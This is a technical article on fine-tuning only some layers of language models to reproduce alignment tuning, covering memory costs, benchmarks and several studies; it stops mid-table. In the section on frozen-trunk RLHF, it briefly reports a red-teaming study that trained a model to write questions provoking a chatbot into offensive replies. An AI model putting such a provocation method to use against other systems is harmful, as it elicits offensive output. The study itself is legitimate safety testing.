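# Fine-tuning only selected layers to reproduce full alignment tuning

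## What it means to train only some layers

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when its developers train it to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues text fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or decline harmful requests. Alignment tuning is a shorter second stage that teaches the model to do these things, and it usually updates every weight in the network. Partial training updates only some layers and leaves the others unchanged. Researchers adopted it largely to save memory, but its results are also evidence about which layers have to change for a model to follow instructions.

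### The parts of the model

Nearly all the models in these experiments are decoder-only transformers. Such a model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses an embedding table to turn each token into a vector. In Llama-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023 and that is often used in this field, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers that have the same structure but different weights. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector, and the running sum from the embedding to the end of the stack is called the residual stream. An output head then converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next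 token.

Because the layers share one stream, a frozen layer still adds its output to that stream, and a change in one layer alters the input to everything after it. For an early layer that is almost the whole network, and for the last layer it is only the output head.

### Three ways of tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training a model to predict the next token, using example instructions paired with good answers. The loss is the negative log-probability of the text, summed over its tokens. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Savine, 2025) gives this as the general training objective of language models. In SFT, developers usually include only the answer's tokens in the sum.

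Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, one chosen ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$). It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_w - r_l)\big)\right], \qquad r_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x), \quad i \in \{w, l\}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how closely the trained model must stay to the frozen copy. The loss falls when the probability of the chosen answer, relative to the frozen copy, rises faster than that of the rejected answer. DPO needs no separate reward model.

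GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model samples a group of answers to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and each answer receives an advantage, which *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{s}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting from the reference model. If the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

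All three objectives produce a gradient for each weight, which gives the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. Full fine-tuning applies these gradients to every weight. Freezing a layer keeps its weights fixed, though signals still pass through it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each chosen weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small addition, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the addition has 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the original's 16.8 million. LoRA restricts how a matrix may change, while freezing restricts which layers may change, and an experimenter can combine them by using LoRA in only some of the layers.

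### Counting weights and memory

The sizes of the matrices in Llama-2-7B, which Savine lists in full, are enough to work out what any choice of layers amounts to.

| Part of Llama-2-7B | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, one layer | 4 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 67.1 million |
| Feed-forward, one layer | 3 × 4,096 × 11,008 | 135.3 million |
| One whole layer | | 202.4 million |
| All 32 layers | | 6,476 million |
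| Embedding | 32,000 × 4,096 | 131.1 million |
| Output head | 4,096 × 32,000 | 131.1 million |
| Whole model | | 6,738 million |

Two layers, the embedding and the output head together have 667 million weights, 9.9% of the model. The two layers alone are 6%. The choice to train the embedding and head therefore matters, especially in models with large vocabularies. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *MISA*, leave both frozen during fine-tuning for this reason.

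Training needs much more memory than running a model. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight it updates, one of the gradient and one of its square. Under the accounting that *ZeRO* (2019) set out and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses, each trained weight takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a high-precision master copy and 8 for Adam's averages. A frozen weight takes only the first 2. Full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B thus needs about 108 GB before counting activations, the intermediate results that training stores during the forward pass. Training only the embedding, the head and two transformer layers needs about 23 GB, of which 13.5 GB holds all the model's weights and 9.3 GB holds the gradients, master copies and averages for the trained ones.

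Real set-ups differ. *BAdam* (Luo, Yu and Li, 2024) counts 18 bytes per weight because it holds gradients at higher precision. *LISA* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a measured peak of 59 GB for full tuning of Llama-2-7B and 23 GB for the 10% configuration. The 59 GB figure is under 9 bytes per weight, so the software must have stored the optimiser's data more compactly or spread it over several processors. The exact match at 23 GB is partly luck, since a measured peak includes activations.

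Frozen weights still take up memory. Lodhi, Zhou and Burkholz (2026), in *RoSA*, broke down peak memory for a run on Llama-2-7B that trained about a quarter of the layers at a time and kept Adam's averages for only some of those layers' weights. The model's weights took 12.6 GiB, activations and other allocations 13.9 GiB, gradients 3.6 GiB and the optimiser 2.5 GiB. Once most layers are frozen, freezing more saves little gradient or optimiser memory.

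### Why late layers are the cheapest to train

Backpropagation computes gradients by starting at the loss and working back towards the input. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (Boughammoura, 2026) separates the two calculations at each weight matrix $W$. If $x$ is the matrix's input and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss at its output, the gradient for the matrix's own weights is $\delta x^\top$. The other calculation gives the error signal, $W^\top \delta$, which is the only one of the two results passed back to earlier parts of the network.

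For a frozen matrix, training can skip the weight gradient $\delta x^\top$, but it can skip the backpropagated error $W^\top \delta$ only if nothing earlier is being trained. If layer 5 of 32 is the earliest layer being trained, the error signal must pass back through layers 32 to 6, whether or not they are frozen, and can stop at layer 5. If only layer 32 is being trained, the signal can stop there, near the start of the backward pass.

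Luo and colleagues timed this on Llama 3-8B. A backward pass took 0.64 seconds when it computed gradients for all layers, 0.33 seconds when only the first layer was trained, and 0.03 seconds when only the last was. Training only the first layer took about half as long as training all of them, as expected if the two calculations take roughly the same time and frozen layers need only one. The backward pass can therefore take about ten times as long for one layer as for another with the same number of weights, depending on their depth.

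The backward pass must run from the output back to the earliest trained part of the network. Training two late layers and the embedding therefore requires a full backward pass, because the embedding comes before every layer. LoRA additions in every layer, however small, do not shorten the backward pass either, because the earliest of them are in the first layer.

Freezing layers also reduces activation memory. The stored input $x$ is needed to compute $\delta x^\top$ but not $W^\top \delta$, so a frozen layer on the signal's path can discard some of the activations it would otherwise store. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts this saving at about 20% of a layer's activations in Llama-like models without memory-saving attention software. Layers before the earliest trained one don't need to store anything for the backward pass.

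Training only some layers doesn't shorten the forward pass, which still runs through every layer. If the early layers are frozen, one could in principle compute their output once for each training text and reuse it. Lodhi and colleagues considered this for Llama-2-7B, estimating that it would take about 200 GiB of storage per 100,000 texts, but did not build it. In their runs, each step sped up by at most 27% as the trained layers moved later.

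The rule about depth assumes that a single loss at the output trains every layer. *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026) departs from this by stopping the task's gradient halfway down the network and training the first half on a separate objective, reconstructing features. With both SFT and GRPO, its results were competitive with ordinary training or better, and it used less memory. But almost all work on partial training uses the single loss.

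### Measuring whether partial training works

Four benchmarks come up repeatedly. MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions, and a strong model such as GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to those of a fixed reference model. IFEval measures how often a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, scored on the final number.

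GSM8K tests mathematics, not instruction following, but results on it often appear in arguments about alignment. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, for example, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) use a gain on GSM8K as their main evidence that alignment is localised in certain layers. A model can get better at arithmetic without getting better at following instructions, and the reverse also happens.

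A raw score also does not show how much of the effect of full tuning a partial method reproduces. For that, the natural measure is the recovery fraction:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{S_{\text{partial}} - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $S$ is the score of the partially trained, fully tuned or base model. A recovery fraction of 0 means no gain over the base model, and 1 means the whole gain of full tuning. In the BAdam experiments, for example, Llama-2-7B scored 3.93 on MT-Bench before tuning. After three passes over the instruction data, it scored 5.16 with full tuning and 4.87 with BAdam, which trains one group of weights at a time. The recovery fraction is 0.94 / 1.23, or 76%.

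One pass earlier in the same two runs, full tuning scored 4.73 and BAdam 5.21, so BAdam's gain was 160% of full tuning's. The comparison therefore depends on when training stops, since at the later stopping point BAdam's gain was a quarter smaller than full tuning's.

This problem gets worse as the denominator, the gain from full tuning, shrinks. If the partial model's score is off by 0.1, which can easily happen with 80 questions and a model as the judge, the fraction moves by 0.08 when full tuning gains 1.23 points and by 0.5 when it gains 0.2. When full tuning lowers the score, the fraction no longer makes sense. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Pan and colleagues found that full tuning slightly lowered Llama-2-7B's score, from 45.87 to 45.66. Their own method raised it to 46.21, which gives a recovery fraction of −1.6, while LoRA lowered it to 45.50 and gets a higher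 fraction, +1.8.

The denominator can also be negative on the benchmark that the tuning was meant to improve. Luo and colleagues report that Llama 3-8B scored below the base model on MT-Bench after full tuning at the higher of their two learning rates. A recovery fraction is only as reliable as the full-tuning run it uses, because a badly tuned baseline makes every other method look better. The fraction is most useful where full tuning gains a lot, and it should always be reported with the three scores used to calculate it.

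### Fixed, learned and changing subsets

Experiments also differ in how they choose the layers. With a fixed subset, the experimenter names the layers in advance, for instance the last eight, and trains the same ones throughout. With a learned subset, the choice depends on some measurement of the model or the data. With a changing subset, the layers change during the run, either at random or on a schedule, so a layer may be frozen at one step and trained at a later one.

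When the trained subset changes during a run, the share of weights being updated at any one moment can be smaller than the share updated by the end. In Lodhi and colleagues' main Llama-2-7B run, these shares were 7.4% and 18.8%. The first determines memory use, but the second is fairer for comparing how much of the model had to change with a run that trains a fixed subset.

The same paper compares fixed and changing subsets of layers on eight commonsense question sets, always training the final layer and output head. Full tuning averaged 80.0%, a changing group of about eight layers 79.1%, and a fixed group covering the ninth to sixteenth layers 78.3%. Fixed groups starting at the seventeenth and twenty-fifth layers, which need the fewest resources to train, scored 30.1% and 33.7%, no better than guessing on these questions. Scores that low suggest failed training runs more than layers that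 are somewhat less useful to train, and the paper does not report repeats of these runs.

There are four competing views on which layers to train. The first is that training the last layers is enough, because pretraining has already supplied the knowledge and alignment mainly changes how the model expresses it. The second is that some layers matter more than others regardless of position, and that measurement can identify them. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) does this by measuring how much each layer changes the model's internal representations. Third, Zhao and colleagues argue that tuning helps most in the middle layers, roughly those between 20% and 80% of the way through the network. The fourth view, which Pan and colleagues put into practice with LISA, is that no particular layers need to be chosen, because training a few randomly selected layers at a time, and changing the selection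 during training, works as well as training all of them.

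## The view that training the last layers is enough

A pretrained model already assigns some probability to helpful answers, and on the last-layers view, alignment tuning mainly has to make them more probable than the alternatives. The last layers are the natural place to do this because they make the final changes to the residual stream before the output head. Early layers hold general features of language, which a few thousand training examples could more easily damage than improve. Late layers were also the fastest to train in Luo and colleagues' timings.

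This argument, which is not specific to alignment, came from image recognition, and researchers tested it on text classifiers before anyone applied it to chatbots.

### From gradual unfreezing to frozen BERT

Researchers in image recognition had found that a network's features become less general from the first layer to the last, and they often trained only the last layers of a pretrained network. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, adapted the idea to language with a method called ULMFiT. Their model had three recurrent layers, an older design than the transformer. They pretrained it on Wikipedia, continued training all of it on text from the target task, and then added a classifier. To train the model to classify, they used gradual unfreezing, in which they trained only the last layer for one pass over the data, then the last two,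 and so on until every layer was training. Each layer's learning rate was the next layer's divided by 2.6.

This schedule assumes that late layers should change first and most, but it ends up training every layer. Howard and Ruder also tested training only the last layer. On a question-classification task, this gave an error rate of 16.1%, compared with 6.9% for full tuning and 13.4% for a model with no pretraining. On news topics, the error rate was 8.4%, compared with 5.8% for full tuning and 6.8% without pretraining. Film reviews were the only task where training the last layer did slightly better than full tuning, with an error rate of 6.5% against 6.9%. Howard and Ruder attributed the poor results to underfitting, since training the last layer alone could never bring the training error to zero.

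Lee, Tang and Lin (2019), in *What Would Elsa Do?*, tested how many of a transformer's last layers need fine-tuning. They used BERT and RoBERTa, which process a whole text at once and, with a small added classifier, assign it a label or score. They froze the embedding and at least the first half of the layers, trained the rest on a standard set of language tasks, and averaged five runs. They then counted how many trained layers each model needed to reach 90% of its fully tuned score, excluding CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, as an outlier. The 12-layer BERT needed three and the 12-layer RoBERTa five. The 24-layer BERT needed six and the 24-layer RoBERTa seven.

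Ninety per cent of a score is a lenient criterion, because a model can score well on some of these tests with every transformer layer frozen. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, a classifier that labels every pair a paraphrase scores about 81. The recovery fraction corrects for this. Untuned BERT has no score on these tasks, so the table uses the run that trained only the output layers as its base.

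| Task (12-layer BERT) | Output layers only | Last three layers | All layers | Share of full score | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B, sentence similarity | 78.1 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 99% | 93% |
| MNLI, inference | 56.4 | 82.0 | 84.2 | 97% | 92% |
| QNLI, question answering as inference | 74.5 | 89.5 | 91.4 | 98% | 89% |
| QQP, duplicate questions | 72.0 | 85.3 | 87.9 | 97% | 84% |
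| SST-2, sentiment | 84.9 | 90.8 | 92.7 | 98% | 76% |
| CoLA, grammaticality | 29.4 | 47.5 | 58.3 | 81% | 63% |
| RTE, inference | 57.5 | 62.3 | 67.6 | 92% | 48% |
| MRPC, paraphrase | 81.5 | 85.4 | 90.3 | 95% | 44% |

By this measure, tuning the last three layers reproduces nearly all the benefit of full tuning on some tasks and less than half on others. The comparison may understate the benefit of tuning only those layers, because every run used the learning rate that worked best for full tuning. On SST-2, the 24-layer models scored higher with 12 to 16 layers frozen than with none.

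In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) investigated why tasks differ. They tuned all of BERT and measured how far each layer's representations moved from the pretrained model's. For MNLI, even the second-to-last layer had a similarity of 0.84. For SQuAD, where the model must find an answer in a passage, the representations began to diverge after layer 7. For dependency parsing, which recovers the grammatical structure of a sentence, they diverged starting at layer 4 or 5.

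Such measurements cannot show which layers need to change. Merchant and colleagues point out that the layers nearest the loss may change most because gradients weaken on the way back through the network. Their freezing experiments tested directly which layers need to change, and ranked the tasks in the same order. MNLI accuracy held up until the freeze reached the last two layers, SQuAD performance fell once three or fewer layers could change, and parsing got worse with even fewer layers frozen.

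They also cut layers off the end of BERT and tuned what remained. Three layers were enough to come close to the full model on MNLI, and five on SQuAD. When a quarter of the layers can nearly match the full model, success from training only a few layers may reflect how easy the task is. Parsing needed changes in earlier layers too, even though previous studies had found much of the relevant grammar in BERT's pretrained representations. A model can therefore contain the necessary information and still need training beyond its last layers to use it fully.

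### Frozen trunks in early reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model, called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model keeps the policy from producing only a single high-scoring answer. The policy, the reference model, the reward model and usually a value model, which predicts the reward before the answer is finished, all have to fit in memory.

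DeepMind published three systems in 2022 that saved memory by freezing the early layers of 80-layer models. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, trained Gopher, a 280-billion-weight model, to write questions that provoke a chatbot into offensive replies. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, report that Perez and colleagues froze 80% of the layers during reinforcement learning. Menick and colleagues themselves froze the first 48 layers, or 60%, during the reinforcement learning of GopherCite, a version of Gopher that supports its answers with quotations. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes the third system, Sparrow, a dialogue agent built on the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla. Sparrow's developers froze the first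 64 layers and trained the last 16 in both the policy and the reward models.

Freezing the same early layers in every model means that the models can share them. Let $T$ be the frozen trunk, $F_0$ the original last layers with the output head, and $F_\theta$ the copy in training. For a text $x$,

$$h = T(x), \qquad \pi_{\text{ref}} = F_0(h), \qquad \pi_\theta = F_\theta(h)$$

The program computes $h$ once and uses it for both models. In Sparrow, the reference model therefore needs only 16 extra layers and a forward pass through them, a fifth of what a separate copy would need. Sparrow's developers ran five models at once in this way and called the arrangement a hydra. A 64-layer trunk with five sets of 16 layers has 144 layers in total, compared with 400 for five separate models.

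The open-source library trlX, which Havrilla and colleagues described in 2023, offers this design as a setting that specifies how many final layers to unfreeze. The library trains those layers, keeps a frozen copy of them as the reference model, and runs both on the output of the frozen lower layers, which the two share. If the user unfreezes every layer, no layers can be shared and the reference must be a complete second model.

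However, sharing does not depend on freezing early layers. Hydra-PPO, a 2023 method described in *TLCR* (2024), also combines the models needed for RLHF into one, using components that can be switched on and off. LoRA makes this simple because switching off the trained additions restores the original model exactly, whichever layers they are in. This made saving memory a weaker reason to train only the last layers.

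In DeepMind's systems, reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour considerably through its later layers. Perez and colleagues started from a supervised model whose questions drew offensive replies 8.7% of the time, and reinforcement learning with the weakest drift penalty raised this to 42.3%. Of the resulting questions, 78% contained the word "invisible", so the policy had learned to repeat one successful approach. In GopherCite, reinforcement learning raised the share of first answers that raters found plausible and well supported from 50% to 61% on short factual questions, and from 36% to 46% on requests for explanations. But GopherCite's supervised stage had already trained everything except the embeddings, so these gains don't show whether late layers could have learned the whole task.

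The three papers' main experiments compare reinforcement learning with prompting, supervised training, or choosing the best of several samples. None compares a partly frozen model with a fully trained one. Sparrow's training, for example, reduced violations of most of its rules, but not of the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. Its developers suggested that the causes were persuasive search results, a shortage of training data for those rules, and raters with no experience of the rule-breaking tests. Without a fully trained version for comparison, nobody can tell whether freezing 64 layers also contributed to these failures.

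### LinguaMap and the language of the answer

*LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) did include a fully tuned control. It studied models that solve a problem correctly but answer in the wrong language. Given English instructions and questions in another language, Qwen-3-32B answered 60.5% of MMLU questions correctly but used the question's language only 8.4% of the time. Bloom-7.1B, an older multilingual model, used the question's language more often but got far fewer answers right.

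To find where the models settle on a language, Tamo and colleagues applied the output head to each layer's vectors, a technique called the logit lens, and identified the language of the resulting words. In Qwen-3-32B, English dominated until about layer 55 of 64. They also compared each layer's vectors for the same prompt in English and in another language. The similarity was about 0.99 for Spanish and French and just under 0.9 for Hindi from layer 6 to layer 55, then fell slightly. In Bloom it fell much further over the last layers, to 0.36 for Arabic. They concluded that early layers bring languages into a common form, middle layers work on the problem, and late layers put the answer into a particular language.

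They then trained only the last two layers of Qwen and the last layer of Bloom. They used 2,000 MMLU questions on business subjects in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, with written-out reasoning in the language of the question. They tested the models on other MMLU subjects, MGSM arithmetic problems, and XQuAD questions, which are answered from a passage. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of answers in the right language and the second is the task score. "Mixed" prompts have English instructions and a question in another language, and "distractor" prompts add English text to a prompt in another language.

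| Model and test | Before tuning | All layers | Last layers | Random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU, mixed | 8.4 / 60.5 | 99.9 / 78.8 | 99.6 / 74.4 | 98.3 / 1.7 |
| Qwen, MGSM, one language | 65.6 / 66.6 | 99.5 / 90.5 | 99.2 / 86.8 | 65.9 / 0.1 |
| Qwen, MGSM, mixed | 6.8 / 57.0 | 95.0 / 87.0 | 98.6 / 84.6 | 53.8 / 0.0 |
| Qwen, XQuAD, one language | 81.1 / 55.5 | 100 / 57.6 | 99.8 / 55.9 | 47.4 / 0.4 |
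| Qwen, XQuAD, mixed | 11.0 / 52.7 | 100 / 51.9 | 100 / 53.5 | 97.9 / 1.1 |
| Qwen, XQuAD, distractor | 42.0 / 15.8 | 76.0 / 17.8 | 97.6 / 18.1 | 37.8 / 0.0 |
| Bloom, MMLU, mixed | 29.5 / 22.3 | 99.9 / 33.7 | 98.7 / 21.1 | 55.6 / 0.0 |
| Bloom, MGSM, one language | 34.0 / 0.7 | 100 / 1.5 | 100 / 3.6 | 69.5 / 0.0 |
| Bloom, MGSM, mixed | 18.4 / 0.4 | 100 / 2.2 | 99.6 / 2.0 | 68.0 / 0.0 |
| Bloom, XQuAD, one language | 98.3 / 4.2 | 99.9 / 16.9 | 99.9 / 20.8 | 54.1 / 0.0 |
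| Bloom, XQuAD, mixed | 71.2 / 6.6 | 99.9 / 21.0 | 99.8 / 21.0 | 43.1 / 0.0 |
| Bloom, XQuAD, distractor | 69.4 / 0.7 | 97.0 / 7.0 | 98.2 / 7.0 | 26.2 / 0.0 |

Training only the last layers worked as well as training the whole network for choosing the language, and better on Qwen's distractor prompts. Accuracy varied more. For Qwen, training the last layers recovered 76% of the accuracy gain from full tuning on MMLU and 84% to 92% on MGSM. Much of the MMLU gap came from Arabic, where full tuning reached 83% and last-layer training reached 67%. For Bloom, full tuning raised MMLU accuracy by 11 points, but training only the last layer did not raise it.

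The MMLU scores probably overstate how well training the last layers works. Tamo and colleagues tried 25 combinations of layers and training length, and the MMLU scores they report for the last layers match the best of those runs on the same questions. They did not use MGSM or XQuAD to choose a combination, so those benchmarks give a fairer comparison.

The random-layer control is much weaker evidence than its scores suggest. Guessing would get about 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, so a score below 2% means that training broke the model's ability to give a usable answer. Some late-layer runs failed the same way. When Tamo and colleagues trained Qwen's last four layers for five passes over the data, accuracy fell to 2.1%, although training the last five for as long gave 58.5%. Such erratic results suggest unstable training, which could also explain why the random layers failed. A better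 control would train an equally large block of early or middle layers, with its own learning rate.

Tamo and colleagues also repeated their layer-by-layer measurements after tuning and found that the middle layers' similarity across languages had not changed. They took this as evidence that tuning had changed only the late layers. But freezing guarantees this result, because frozen layers compute exactly the same vectors for a given prompt before and after tuning.

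### From language choice to instruction following

Training only the last layers is especially well suited to changing the language of a response. By Qwen's late layers, the model has often computed the answer and only has to express it in Hindi or Spanish. Tone, format and the wording of a refusal are similar, since they involve choosing between continuations the model could already produce. By contrast, the model has to work out whether a request is harmful, or which of two conflicting instructions applies, before it can choose a response. A late layer can use that information if earlier layers have put it in the residual stream, but training the late layer cannot make frozen earlier layers compute it.

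The last layers can indirectly influence the frozen ones, because each word they produce is fed back through the whole network as input for the next. If late layers are trained to produce the steps of a solution, the frozen layers can use those steps. This may be why Qwen's score on mixed-language arithmetic rose from 57% to 85% after only two of its layers were trained on business questions. This indirect influence is also the best reason to expect late-layer training to help with more than style.

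Bloom's results in English suggest that a model can answer in the right language without following an instruction to do so. The training prompts had English instructions, but the questions, reasoning and answers that the models learned to produce were all in other languages. Before tuning, Bloom answered English questions in English 99% of the time. This fell to 87.5% after training in the setting that Tamo and colleagues chose, and to as low as 35% in other settings. A model that had learned to answer in the language of the question would have stayed near 99%, so Bloom had partly just learned to avoid English. Qwen's two-layer version still answered 98% of English questions in English, but training a third layer for the same time cut this to 30%.

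LinguaMap therefore supports the last-layers view for behaviour that depends on how the model expresses an answer it can already find. Instruction following also includes understanding what the user wants, and the evidence for that part is less favourable. Some supervised runs that train only late layers fail badly, and DPO experiments have compared early and late layers directly.

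## The view that important layers can be identified and the rest frozen

Training the last layers means choosing layers by position. *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment* (Shi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called ILA, which is the most detailed attempt to choose them by measurement instead, at least for alignment.

ILA ranks individual weight matrices, which Shi and colleagues call layers. Llama-2-7B has 225 of them, seven in each transformer layer plus the output head. Training "10% of layers" in ILA's sense therefore means training about 22 matrices, which could fill three transformer layers or be scattered over 22, so it does not mean training a tenth of the network's depth. The share of weights trained also depends on which matrices are chosen. In Llama-2-7B, 30% of the matrices would hold 17% of the weights if they all came from attention and 45% if they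 all came from the feed-forward parts.

### How ILA ranks the matrices

ILA begins with an ordinary tuning run, usually with LoRA, and continues until the loss is stable, meaning that it changes by less than a small amount $\epsilon$ from step to step. Each matrix $i$ has then moved from its pretrained value $W_i$ by some change $\Delta W_i$. ILA multiplies that change by a mask $\gamma_i$:

$$W_i^{\text{mask}} = W_i + \gamma_i\,\Delta W_i, \qquad \gamma_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

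A mask of 1 keeps what the matrix learned, and a mask of 0 puts the pretrained matrix back. The aim is to find the masks that give the lowest loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the tuning data while keeping only a limited number of changes:

$$\min_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta^{\text{mask}})\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \gamma \rVert < H$$

Here $\theta^{\text{mask}}$ is the model with its masks applied, and $H$ is the size limit. With 225 matrices there are $2^{225}$ possible combinations of masks, far too many to try. ILA therefore lets each mask take any value between 0 and 1, computed as the logistic function of a score, $\gamma_i = \sigma(s_i)$. It freezes all the weights, including the LoRA additions, and learns only the 225 scores $s_i$ by gradient descent. The matrices with the highest final scores count as the most important.

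The chain rule shows what such a score measures. The gradient for one score is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_i} = \gamma_i(1-\gamma_i)\left\langle \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_i^{\text{mask}}},\, \Delta W_i \right\rangle$$

so a score rises when applying more of that matrix's change would lower the loss, and falls when it would raise the loss. All the other changes are in place while this happens. The score thus describes how useful a change is inside a model that has already been tuned everywhere. If the matrix had been frozen from the start, the others might have learned to make up for it, and the score cannot register that.

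The relaxed problem that Shi and colleagues solve also omits the size limit $H$, which they include in their original statement of the problem. Nothing in the relaxed version penalises keeping a change, so ILA ranks the matrices by importance but doesn't determine how many are important. The experimenter chooses the cutoff, and Shi and colleagues used 75%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

They also prove that the result depends little on when the first stage stops. If the loss has settled and the weights then move by at most a constant times $\epsilon$ per step, one gradient step on the masks gives nearly the same answer at neighbouring stopping points. This makes the ranking reproducible but does not show that it is correct. In practice, the first stage could end after a quarter to a half of the usual training, and the second stage took 11 minutes on a 7-billion-weight model.

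### How closely the rankings agree

Shi and colleagues ranked the matrices using three instruction datasets: Alpaca-GPT4, with 52,000 examples written by GPT-4; LIMA, with 1,000 carefully chosen examples; and No Robots, with 10,000 written by people. They report that the top 75% of matrices from each ranking overlap by nearly 90%, measured by Jaccard similarity (the number of matrices in both sets divided by the number in either).

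Two large sets overlap a lot by chance. If each contains a random 75% of the matrices, they share 0.75 × 0.75, or 56% of all matrices, and together cover 94%. Their expected Jaccard similarity is 0.5625 / 0.9375 = 0.60, and no two sets of this size can have a similarity below 0.50. The overlap between the bottom quarters, the matrices that ILA would freeze, is easier to interpret. If the 75% sets have Jaccard similarity $J$, their bottom quarters share a fraction $6J/(1+J) - 2$ of their matrices, which is 25% for random sets.

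| What differs between the two rankings | Jaccard similarity, top 75% | Bottom quarter in common |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (random sets) | 0.60 | 25% |
| Random seed | 0.91–0.92 | 86–88% |
| Dataset | 0.89–0.93 | 83–89% |
| LoRA or full fine-tuning, same dataset | 0.80–0.86 | 67–77% |
| Starting value of the scores | 0.78–0.88 | 63–81% |
| Llama 2-7B or Mistral-7B | 0.66–0.75 | 39–57% |

The agreement between datasets is still clear after this correction. Changing the dataset alters the ranking no more than changing the random seed does, even though one of the three datasets is 52 times the size of another and their text comes from sources ranging from hired writers to GPT-4.

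The ranking also depends on the starting value of the scores, which is an arbitrary setting. Changing it from 4 to 1 on a single dataset moved the ranking further than changing the dataset did. A starting value of 4 gives a mask of 0.98, and a starting value of 1 gives 0.73, so the two runs evaluate the matrices in versions of the tuned model that are weakened by different amounts. The ranking therefore partly reflects how the matrices were measured, rather than properties of the model alone.

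### What happens to the scores

Freezing about the lowest-ranked quarter of layers usually improved results slightly. Shi and colleagues tested this with both LoRA and full fine-tuning on Llama 2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, using LIMA and Alpaca-GPT4. They also tested it with LoRA on Llama 2-13B, using LIMA and No Robots. The MT-Bench score rose in all 14 comparisons, by 0.10 to 0.27 points out of 10.

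A single gain of that size would be weak evidence. If scores on individual questions vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average over 80 questions has a standard error of about 0.2. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the error, and Shi and colleagues averaged three rounds of grading, but neither removes the variation between training runs. They also give two MT-Bench scores, 4.33 and 4.15, for what appears to be the same ILA run on Llama 2-7B, and that gap is as large as most of the gains. Still, 14 increases out of 14 are hard to attribute to chance, even though the comparisons share models and questions.

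A likely reason for the improvement is that freezing limits overfitting. The largest gain came from Llama 2-7B with LoRA on LIMA, where the baseline trained on 1,000 examples for 20 epochs at a high learning rate. It scored 54.5 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, compared with 62.1 for full fine-tuning on the same data. When training degrades the model this much, training less of it may help regardless of which part is frozen.

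Testing whether the ranking matters requires comparing it with other ways of freezing the same number of matrices. Shi and colleagues report such a comparison for Llama 2-7B fine-tuned with LoRA on the No Robots dataset.

| Frozen matrices | MT-Bench | Vicuna questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 5.78 | 44.58 |
| Random, first draw | 3.96 | 5.72 | 44.23 |
| Random, second draw | 3.89 | 5.62 | 43.98 |
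| The first in the network | 3.71 | 5.58 | 44.02 |
| The last in the network | 3.99 | 5.65 | 44.61 |
| Lowest-ranked by ILA | 4.15 | 5.90 | 45.78 |

ILA's choice scored best on all three tests, and random freezing did not help, which counts against the overfitting explanation in this setting. But only two random choices were tested, and the better one scored 0.19 below ILA on MT-Bench, about the same as the gap between the two scores reported for ILA itself. Freezing the first matrices did the most harm, and freezing the last did almost none. This is the opposite of what the last-layers view implies, though each result comes from a single run.

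To test the more ambitious claim that a small minority of matrices is enough, Shi and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on No Robots with LoRA in 10%, 20% and 30% of its matrices. They also ranked Mistral's matrices using the scores from Llama 2-7B, which is possible because both models have 32 layers with the same seven matrices in each.

| Matrices with LoRA (Mistral-7B) | MT-Bench | Vicuna questions | MMLU |
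|---|---|---|---|
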